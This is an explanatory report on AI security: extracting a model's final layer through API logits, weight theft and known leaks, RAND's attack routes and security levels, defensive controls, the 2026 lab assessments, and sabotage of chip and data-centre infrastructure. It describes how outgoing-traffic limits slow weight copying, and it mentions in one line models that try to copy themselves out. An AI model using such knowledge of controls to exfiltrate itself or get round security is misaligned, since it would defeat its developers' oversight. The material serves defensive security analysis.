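The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the width is 2,000, each output contains 100,000 scores, but they depend on only 2,000 numbers. Someone who collects more than 2,000 sets of scores will find that each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens reveals the width, and the same calculation recovers the table of weights, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

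Carlini and colleagues used the method on two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of each and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, but did not publish the number. They estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000.

The method needs far more detailed scores than an ordinary answer contains. Carlini's team got them by combining API features that reported tokens' probabilities and let customers adjust the tokens' scores. The team warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

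Even an unrestricted version of the attack would leave almost all of a large model hidden. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, the last layer would hold 2 billion weights, or 0.2 percent of the total. The attack can recover that layer because it is a single matrix multiplication. Earlier layers combine their inputs in more complicated ways, and Carlini and colleagues had no practical way to recover them from a production model. A competitor would learn something about the model's size but could not run it without stealing the rest of the weights.

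## Stealing a model's weights, and how they are guarded

Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, including the layers that nobody has recovered through an API. The weights are the product of the developer's data, unpublished methods and months of computing. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Leading models now take billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Using a finished model costs far less, at under half a cent per thousand tokens according to RAND. A thief can also run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or bans.

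### What else a thief needs

A thief needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which requires 11 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, plus some memory for working data. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts the number of chips to three, at some loss of quality. A small group could then use the model privately, but offering it to millions of people would take thousands of chips.

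The thief also needs a program that passes data through the model's layers in the right order. RAND thought a thief might be able to work out a model's design from the structure of its weights. Free software already runs the common designs, and a few skilled engineers could probably adapt it to an unusual one. Building a better successor would take a whole research team. Criminals who lack the chips and staff could still sell the files or demand a ransom.

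### The known leaks

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small US company that sells tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. NovelAI's new image model was on file-sharing networks within days of its launch. The company could not withdraw it, because hobbyists were running it at home and blending its weights into their own models. This is the clearest public case of an outsider stealing weights, but the stolen model was a specialised version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public.

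Meta's LLaMA weights leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta began giving them to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone, apparently an approved recipient, posted them as a public download. The four versions totaled about 235 gigabytes. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. Mistral had trained the original model starting from Llama 2, which Meta had published.

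RAND cited the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as at least one case, and arguably two, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. In both, the weights got out through people the owner had chosen to trust. None of the three leaks involved a leading developer's unreleased flagship model, and no company or government is known to have publicly confirmed the theft of one. The contractors who misused Mythos Preview in April 2026 could send it requests but did not get its weights.

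That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND's study is now the usual standard for judging how well a developer guards its weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They included a method if they found a real attack that used it, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said they knew of secret cases.

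| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day |
| Using other people's credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving away a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hiding a back door in a login product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine learning software |
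| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading data from a computer's electrical emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor that holds information |
| Human methods | 5 | Bribing an employee or planting a job candidate |

Strong protection in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company may guard its main copy of a model well but still lose the model through a forgotten test copy. Some physical methods are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

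### The five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level to match each one. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Extra login checks, prompt software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security tests |
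| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Far fewer people with access, software that resists copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, highly trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

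A layer of defence is independent if it still works when the others fail. If each layer had a one in ten chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, two layers would fail together once in 100 attacks, and four once in 10,000. But an administrator who controls several layers, or a flaw in software they all share, can defeat them at once.

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

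### How much of the framework is judgement

Evidence of real attacks supports most of the 38 routes, but the scores for how likely each class of attacker is to succeed are estimates. Most experts commented on fewer than half the routes, and some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND's researchers judged where the centre of opinion lay instead of calculating an average.

The scores also assume the most capable attacker in each class and a victim that is an average technology company with only SL1 security. Each score applies to a single operation, so the danger from repeated attempts is higher. If one attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed is 67 percent.

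The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people who can access its weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The levels are a reasonable way to compare companies, but nobody has measured how often an SL3 system withstands a crime syndicate.

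### Slowing down the copy

The size of the weights is one of the few advantages a defender has. The time a thief needs to send them out of a network is

time in seconds = number of weights × bytes per weight × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Stealing them over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days.

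Sending answers to customers takes far less bandwidth than copying a model's weights. At about four bytes per token, a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens every second. A developer can therefore limit outgoing bandwidth enough to make copying the model very slow while still letting the answers through.

A thief can hide more stolen data in the traffic of a large service. If a service sends out 10 million tokens a second, its traffic is 320 megabits per second. A thief who disguised the weights as one percent of that traffic would need 58 days to steal them, or about two weeks after rounding each weight to half a byte. Using several connections at once would be faster. A traffic limit mainly gives security staff time to notice a theft, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

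The experts who advised RAND argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. For example, engineers sometimes have to move a model between data centres, so the limits need exceptions, and a thief would look for those exceptions first.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls that protect its most capable models, including limits on outgoing traffic. By August, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This hinders both human thieves and models that try to copy themselves out. It also means that any program that needs to download data or software from the internet fails until someone approves the connection.

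### What the other controls cost researchers

Under two-person approval, an employee can't open the weights until a colleague agrees. A thief then has to recruit or deceive two people, or take over two accounts. The control delays urgent work, especially at night, and a colleague who receives dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

A hardware key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. It responds only to the genuine website, so an attacker with a fake login page can't capture anything reusable. Keys are cheap, and the main inconvenience is replacing lost ones without giving one to an impostor. They don't help if malicious software takes over the computer after the employee logs in. Anthropic therefore requires a new login every hour for its most powerful cloud accounts. It also rejects sensitive requests from networks it has not approved,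 even when they come with valid credentials.

An approved-software list lets employees' computers run only programs that security staff have checked. This blocks unfamiliar malware however it arrives, but researchers write and download new code all day, and waiting for approval slows them down. Malicious code can also get past the list as a script run by an approved program such as Python. Approving Python without checking the libraries it loads would not have blocked the poisoned versions of LiteLLM.

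Network separation keeps the machines that hold weights apart from those that employees use for email and browsing, so an intruder who fools a recruiter still has to cross another barrier to reach the model. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers. Researchers would lose online tools and remote work. Engineers could not connect an outside device to find a fault, even if a critical service had stopped.

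Researchers can do much of their work through a restricted interface that lets them run the model and collect results without access to the weight files. Very few people can then copy the model even if many use it, so the argument over how many people have access becomes less important. The restrictions mostly affect people who study a model's internal calculations or change its weights, because they need a more flexible interface that is also harder to secure.

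Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected area of the chip. Before releasing the decryption key, a separate server requests a signed record of the software the chip is running and checks that the company approved that software. In principle, even the owner of the data centre can't read the weights.

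The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although RAND considered it unready for regular use in mid-2024. Nvidia has since built it into several generations of AI chips. It can slow some work, and faults are harder to trace because engineers can't inspect the protected memory. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack on it called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to the inside of a server extracts its secret keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000.

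Installing these controls takes people away from other work. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and the company paused most new product features. Some researchers left model training to help. Most teams had met their targets and returned to their usual work by early summer.

### The December 2026 assessments

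On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. At that level a company should be able to stop most criminals but not a capable state intelligence service. Ynet notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

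Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, agreed with the assessment on the record. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't count how many employees can reach the weights or test whether the traffic limits work. But outsiders can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, so the lack of access does not show that the rating was too low.

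Anthropic's publications also support part of the assessment. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees. In February, Anthropic said its protections did not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have continuous access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. By its own account, Anthropic does not provide all the protection that SL3 requires.

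In its August risk report, Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use novel zero-days. It said no leading developer, itself included, could meet a security standard that covered them. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects guarding the weights to get harder as it rents computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others. Blocking distillation may also make stealing the weights more attractive. The public version of the report leaves out caveats about six of the ten controls, so readers can't tell how well those six work.

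According to ProtoThema, OpenAI replied that protecting its models is a priority and that it uses several kinds of defence, some of which use AI. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute the rating or give any details that outsiders could check.

Four days before the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values. It moved more than 100 additional employees to this work and set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

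Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei said that AI-driven searches were turning up flaws on a similar scale across the industry, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The number shows that Anthropic was looking hard, but without a breakdown by severity it is little help in judging the risk to the weights.

### What other developers disclose

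Other developers have published goals more often than evidence of what they have achieved. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended protection roughly equivalent to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. Elon Musk's xAI had a more modest goal that year, which was to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. Meta said it would restrict access to a model that reached its highest risk category and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which level each company has reached.

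Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download these weights, so guarding copies of them is pointless. A developer still has reason to protect models that it has not yet released or that it keeps private.

### Data-centre staff and Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy calls for its more capable models to have ASL-3 protections, which are different from RAND's SL3. Under ASL-3, the weights should be highly protected against most attackers. In May 2025, days before first applying the standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

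Critics argued later that year that Anthropic was probably still breaking its policy. Claude runs in data centres that belong to large cloud companies, whose staff can access the machines. The policy covered corporate espionage, so the critics thought it had to cover a team of spies inside one of those companies. They doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team.

An Anthropic employee replied that the company did seem to meet the standard. The employee thought it covered partners' staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and stressed that this was a personal impression. The employee added that leaving a type of attacker out of scope did not mean Anthropic would ignore a theft by that type of attacker.

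Much of the dispute is about who counts as a sophisticated insider. If a cloud company's senior engineer counts as one, Anthropic has kept to its policy, but the policy doesn't require defences against some of the people best placed to steal a model. If the engineer doesn't count, Anthropic needs defences that work against someone who controls the building and much of the equipment. Anthropic lists physical attacks among the threats it considers, but the ten controls it has published mostly deal with accounts, software and networks. Confidential computing would protect better against physical attacks, although TEE.fail shows that physical access can defeat some versions of it.

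Public evidence is not enough to determine whether Anthropic broke its policy. A violation has also become harder to prove, because by February 2026 Anthropic had dropped the list of specific controls that earlier editions of the policy required, calling it too rigid. An independent auditor could still test the central claim by asking what a cloud provider's most trusted engineer would have to do to get a readable copy of the weights.

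### Reaching SL4 and SL5

RAND has since applied the same approach to algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain them and propose five levels of protection, which depend mainly on dividing knowledge so that few people see a complete method. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work.

Other researchers are turning SL5 from a list of aims into a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. The online edition (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because a company has to plan those years ahead. The design keeps the weights in an enclave at one site and physically limits how fast data can cross the enclave's boundary,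 even if an attacker controls the software. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a related project with more than 50 participants from AI developers, data centres, chip suppliers and national security.

Many of the people working on SL5 think companies will need the government's help to reach it. RAND expected that a company would probably need the national security community's help to put all the measures in place, including protection equivalent to that for top-secret material. Rosen argues that developers would benefit from the government's expertise and classified threat assessments. Governments can also investigate a job candidate's background in ways that an employer can't. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Anthropic calls protection from states a national security problem that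 companies and governments have to solve together.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, puts more of the responsibility on the companies. She said they "could do a lot more" and should be required to, The Free Press Journal reports. Companies can do much of the work for SL4 without a security agency, such as removing unnecessary accounts, ordering hardware that limits traffic and hiring people who have dealt with state hackers. RAND said in 2024 that several of the most important measures, including confidential computing, were feasible within a year but not yet in wide use. Anthropic's recent progress also came largely from moving its own staff, and the company aims to broadly improve its defences by 1 July 2027.

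Competition discourages companies from strengthening security before their rivals do. Rosen says isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access could slow development. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A company may know how to reach SL4 but put it off because its rivals have not started.

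Government help would not guarantee success either. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Those agencies already vetted their staff and isolated their most sensitive networks. AI developers would have to do better while also serving millions of customers over the internet.

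## Disrupting chip production and AI data centres

An attacker who can't copy a company's designs or model weights may still be able to stop its work. Sabotage is an attack meant to halt or spoil production. Criminals who lock a company's computers for ransom can also halt production, either to pressure the company to pay or as a side effect. Some of the most expensive interruptions in chipmaking have been accidents.

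No conviction for secretly sabotaging a chip factory appears to be public as of early December 2026, and no major chipmaker appears to have admitted suffering such an attack. The clear recent attacks on chip factories are acts of war. In March 2026 Ukraine hit the Kremniy El plant in Bryansk, Russia, with Storm Shadow cruise missiles, and Ukraine's president confirmed the strike. The plant makes more than 1,200 kinds of electronic component, mostly for weapons, according to Verkkouutiset's *Täysosuma Ukrainalta*, and the regional governor reported six deaths. Ukraine's General Staff reported hitting the plant again in July.

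Covert sabotage would be much harder to prove, because a slightly wrong setting looks like an accident. If one step works only 90 percent of the time, a factory can lose a tenth of its working chips. In early 2019 TSMC found that a supplier's faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that factories use to print patterns, had spoiled wafers. It said this would cut that quarter's revenue by about $550 million. Nothing suggests sabotage, but deliberate contamination could have left the same evidence.

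### How a virus stopped TSMC in 2018

On the evening of 3 August 2018, TSMC staff in Taiwan installed software for a new factory machine and connected the machine to the company's network. The machine carried a variant of WannaCry, a malicious program that had infected more than 200,000 users in over 150 countries the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*.

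WannaCry is ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. It did so much damage because it also spreads by itself, without anyone opening an attachment. An infected computer searches the network for others with a particular flaw in Windows file sharing and copies the program onto them, and they then do the same. Microsoft had published a fix in March 2017, 17 months before the TSMC outbreak, but WannaCry infected unpatched Windows 7 machines at TSMC, according to eTeknix's *TSMC Reports Full Recovery From Ransomware Attack*. It reached computers, production equipment and the systems that carry wafers around the factories, and several plants stopped.

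Chip factories often run old software because equipment makers test each machine with one exact version of Windows, and an update could change how the machine behaves. Installing and testing the update also takes an expensive machine out of production. Factories have traditionally protected these computers by keeping them off the internet, but this does not stop malware from spreading when staff connect an infected machine to the internal network.

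TSMC (2018) announced that about 80 percent of the affected machines were working again by 2 p.m. on 5 August, less than two days after the outbreak, and that it expected the rest to recover the next day. According to some later accounts, reaching 80 percent took three days, but TSMC's dated statement is better evidence. Wafers fell four to five days behind schedule, according to eTeknix. The delay was longer than the stoppage, which is plausible because wafers pile up at each stopped machine and then have to wait to be processed.

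TSMC first estimated that the outbreak would reduce third-quarter revenue by about 3 percent, or roughly $250 million, and soon lowered the figure to 2 percent. Manufacturing Dive cites a later report in which TSMC put the loss at nearly $84 million. This figure is lower partly because it measures something different. The percentages covered sales that TSMC expected to be delayed until the next quarter, while the final figure appears to cover only what the outbreak cost the company.

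TSMC blamed "misoperation" during the installation, while a spokesperson said the machine had arrived with the virus already on it. The two accounts are compatible, since staff should have isolated and scanned the machine before connecting it. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, called it "purely our negligence". The people who wrote WannaCry meant to do harm, but there is no sign that anyone aimed it at TSMC, so for TSMC the infection was an accident.

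### Security rules for factory machines

After the outbreak, chipmakers increasingly demanded a certificate that new equipment was free of viruses, a trend that SEMI, the industry's trade association, dates to 2018. Such a certificate is useful at delivery but can't rule out later infection, for example from a USB drive that a technician plugs in.

SEMI has also published standards, with a TSMC manager helping to lead the work on equipment security. SEMI lists what they cover:

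| Standard | Published | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| E187 | January 2022 | Basic security that equipment makers should build in: a supported operating system, network security, protection against malicious software, and monitoring |
| E188 | February 2022 | Keeping malicious software out of a factory when new equipment arrives |
| E191 | After E188 | A common way for machines to report their security status to the factory |

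In *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards*, Amano cites the 2018 stoppage at "a major foundry" as a reason for developing the standards, E187 and E188. E188 deals most directly with TSMC's mistake, while E187 would have made the other machines harder to infect. The standards are voluntary, so a supplier has to follow them only if a customer writes them into a contract. Compliance also takes work, since E187 has 12 core requirements. In *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance*, Padmanabhan describes a guide to meeting them that SEMI and an industry consortium produced years after the standard appeared.

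Factories keep some machines for decades, so rules for new equipment leave many older computers exposed. A factory can put these computers on separate sections of its network and allow only the connections that production needs. An infection may then stop one group of machines instead of several plants, though engineers have to approve and maintain every connection they allow.

### MKS and Applied Materials

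An attack on one company can also halt production at others whose own computers are unharmed. MKS Instruments, an American maker of vacuum, gas-control and power components for chipmaking machines, discovered a ransomware attack on 3 February 2023. MKS (2023) told investors that the attack had affected its ability to process orders, ship products and serve customers in its vacuum and photonics divisions. The company expected to lose about $200 million in revenue that quarter, a fifth of the total, according to Halcyon's *MKS Instruments Anticipates $200M Revenue Hit from Ransomware Attack*.

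Less than two weeks after the discovery, Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip equipment, warned that a disruption at a "major" supplier would reduce its sales in the next quarter by $250 million. Applied did not name the supplier, but the timing makes it very likely that it was MKS. The Record reports that several analysts identified it as MKS, and Bloomberg's *Applied Materials’ Sales Shortfall Linked to Cyberattack at MKS* made the same connection.

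Applied Materials expected to lose more than MKS did, although nobody had attacked Applied. A machine that sells for millions of dollars can't ship without a pressure controller that costs a small fraction of that, so delaying the part delays the whole sale. Applied can't easily buy a substitute, because customers would have to repeat their qualification tests. MKS also supplied Intel, Samsung, TSMC and ASML, which may have had delays they didn't disclose.

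Much of the revenue was only delayed. By May, MKS (2023) had restored its operations and said it was on track to substantially recover the missing revenue by the end of June. Applied had forecast sales of $6.4 billion, plus or minus $400 million, for the affected quarter and reported $6.63 billion. The disruption may therefore have cost it less than it feared, although strong sales elsewhere could have hidden the effect. There is no sign that the attackers chose MKS to hurt Applied or the chip industry.

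### Ransomware in 2025 and 2026

Ransomware can stop production without reaching a factory's machines. A plant needs office systems to receive orders, track materials and print shipping documents, and central software to set which recipe each machine runs on each wafer. Companies also shut down uninfected systems to keep the ransomware from spreading. Some wafers can wait only a few hours between steps before exposure to air or moisture damages them, so even a short interruption can ruin them.

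In August 2025 Data I/O, a small American company whose machines load software onto chips, told investors that a ransomware attack had temporarily affected its production, shipping and receiving. The company is far smaller than MKS or TSMC, and no ransomware attack in 2025 is known to have halted a leading chip factory.

A more important victim was Advantest, a Japanese company that makes machines for testing finished chips, including AI processors. It detected the intrusion on 15 February 2026, isolated the affected systems and brought in outside investigators. Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026) found no mention of significant disruption at its factories. The known harm was the theft of personal information, which the company disclosed to individuals in October, according to Kovacs's *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After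 Ransomware Attack* (2026).

The May 2026 cyberattack on Foxconn disrupted work at some of its factories, and a gang claimed to have stolen customers' designs in the attack. Employees in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Foxconn makes data-centre servers, described a complete network failure. Managers told them to shut down their computers, and they recorded their hours on paper, according to Tech Times' *Foxconn Hit by Major Cyberattack as Ransomware Group Claims Theft* (2026). Foxconn said the affected factories were gradually resuming normal production but gave no figure for lost output.

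In early December Foxconn confirmed another attack. A group called WhiteArmor claimed to have taken 55 gigabytes of employee and supplier data, and the attackers demanded $15 million (Kovacs, 2026, *Foxconn Confirms Server Hack Amid $15 Million Extortion Attempt*). Foxconn said it had secured the servers and that the incident would have no material effect on its operations or finances (Jones, 2026, *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*). This statement covers the whole company, which is so large that a serious problem at one plant could still be immaterial.

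Chip companies are a small share of the industrial businesses hit by ransomware. The security company Dragos counted more than 3,300 industrial organisations hit in a year, over two-thirds of them manufacturers, according to Help Net Security. Criminals attack companies that lose money every hour they are closed, so a chip supplier can become a target even if nobody has a political motive to attack it.

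### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, made the best-known accusation of sabotage at an AI company. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training tasks, as Fortune (2024) reports. The next month it sued the former intern, a doctoral student named Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court. ByteDance alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). It sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, especially for so much.

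ByteDance rejected rumours on social media that the tampering had affected thousands of graphics processors and cost millions of dollars, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. It said the interference had affected a research project in its commercial technology team but none of its official projects or other business. ByteDance played down the damage in public while suing for more than a million dollars, though a claim for damages can include researchers' wasted time as well as computing costs.

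No judgment or settlement is publicly known, so the case still rests on ByteDance's account. Yicai reported that in December 2024, while the suit was pending, a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The research came from ByteDance's commercial technology department and Peking University. The award is evidence of Tian's ability but doesn't help establish whether he tampered with anything.

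### Why tampering looks like ordinary failure

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta reported that training one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 graphics processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most of the interruptions were caused by faulty hardware.

At that rate, engineers would expect about 54 interruptions a week. If the failures were independent, the weekly count would typically vary by about seven in either direction. A saboteur who caused one extra crash a day would add only seven a week, too few to stand out. If each extra crash wasted half an hour, the cluster would lose about 2 percent of its time.

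An insider could do more harm without causing any crashes. Slightly changing how far each training step adjusts the weights, or damaging a small part of the training data, might produce a model that works but performs worse than expected. The company might not suspect sabotage, because its researchers try ideas that fail every week. It also usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no undamaged version for comparison.

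Developers can repeat part of a training run from a saved copy, using separately checked code and different machines. But large clusters rarely give exactly the same result twice, because small rounding differences depend on the order in which chips finish their calculations. Engineers can force a fixed order, but that slows training. It takes fewer resources to record every change to the training code and require a second person to approve it. Those records make it much easier to distinguish a colleague's interference from a broken chip, and would also reveal honest mistakes.

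### The $20,000 attack

RAND's security levels cover theft of a model's weights but not attacks on the data centres where it is trained. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that these data centres are dangerously exposed. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces operators in November 2024.

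The best-known claim in their report is that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The cost comes from a special forces operator, who said a strike on a key component could cost less than $20,000, apparently assuming that the attacker already had the parts. The data centre's security lead then estimated the repair time. The public version omits both people's names, the method and the component, which is sensible if the weakness is real but prevents outsiders from checking the price or the damage.

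| Claim | Source | What the public version hides |
|---|---|---|
| A strike could destroy a key component for under $20,000 | One unnamed special forces operator | The method and component |
| Repairs would take six months to a year | The site's unnamed security lead | Part of the answer and a footnote |
| Inspection can't reliably find tampered parts | Unnamed national security sources | The tampering techniques |
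| Attackers could misuse a management chip found in most servers | Seth Demsey, in private communication | What the attackers could do |
| Chinese entities secretly fund US lawsuits against data centres | Unnamed former security personnel | The groups and lawsuits |

The repair time is the most believable part of the claim, because data centres depend on large electrical and cooling equipment that can take years to arrive. Harris and Harris add that cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. If so, operators should install them even if the full claim is wrong.

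TIME reports second-hand on two incidents described by officials and data-centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre. In the other, they targeted a component whose loss would have closed a different site for months. Neither the companies nor the dates are public, so these reports are among the weakest kinds of evidence.

Harris and Harris also predict that China will quietly delay exports of data-centre parts, and that buyers will mistake this for ordinary shortages. The prediction is almost impossible to test, because any shortage would count as evidence for it, whatever the cause. By October 2026 builders in the Gulf faced delays, but Tahir Gok, a data-centre consultant, attributed many of them to the amount of construction worldwide, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

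### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the attacks. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). In April, the war damaged a second AWS site in Bahrain.

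The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that AWS first estimated it would need at least a day to restore power and connectivity. In September it still had not restored its services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that AWS told customers it could not recover data they had kept only in Bahrain or in one of its UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centres that AWS keeps separate from others in the same region so that one accident won't disable them all. AWS said the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and was more than this arrangement could withstand.

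Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes these as general cloud facilities, smaller than the data centres that companies build for AI. Still, the attacks are the best public evidence on the Gladstone claim. Analysts commonly estimate that Iran's Shahed attack drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, and the sites were out of service for more than six months. But repairs in a war zone are unusually slow, and an attacker in the United States would have to avoid the police before and after the attack.

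A training run for a large model is harder to move to another data centre than a website, which can often move within minutes. The company can store copies of the model's weights elsewhere, but it needs thousands of closely connected chips to continue training, and few sites have that many idle. The UAE is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, which would make a single strike less damaging but also make it harder to use the chips as one machine. Guards and fences can't stop a drone, and EnterpriseAM reports that Iranian officials renewed their threats against Western technology companies in October.

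In a much smaller case in the United States, prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of breaking into an electrical substation that serves data centres in Mesa, Arizona, on 21 June and trying to attach an explosive device to a circuit breaker. They say he burned himself and called the emergency services, and that the explosion and fire caused $150,000 in damage. A grand jury indicted him in October, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). KJZZ does not mention any data centre losing power.

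### Tampering with hardware during manufacture

A saboteur could also alter a server before it reaches the data centre. Each company that makes its chips, assembles its circuit boards or loads its built-in software could add a component or change the code, and the buyer usually can't see inside.

Harris and Harris are particularly concerned about the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and memory. It runs even when the server is off and can read the software that starts the main system. They estimate that the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 percent of these chips, so a successful intrusion there could reach servers around the world, though they do not show that one has happened.

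States have tampered with hardware before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed NSA staff intercepting shipments of network equipment and installing surveillance devices in the equipment before sending it on. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and killed or injured members of Hezbollah and bystanders. Israeli intelligence had arranged for the pagers to be made with explosives inside, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged the operation. These cases show that such tampering is practical, but neither involved AI servers.

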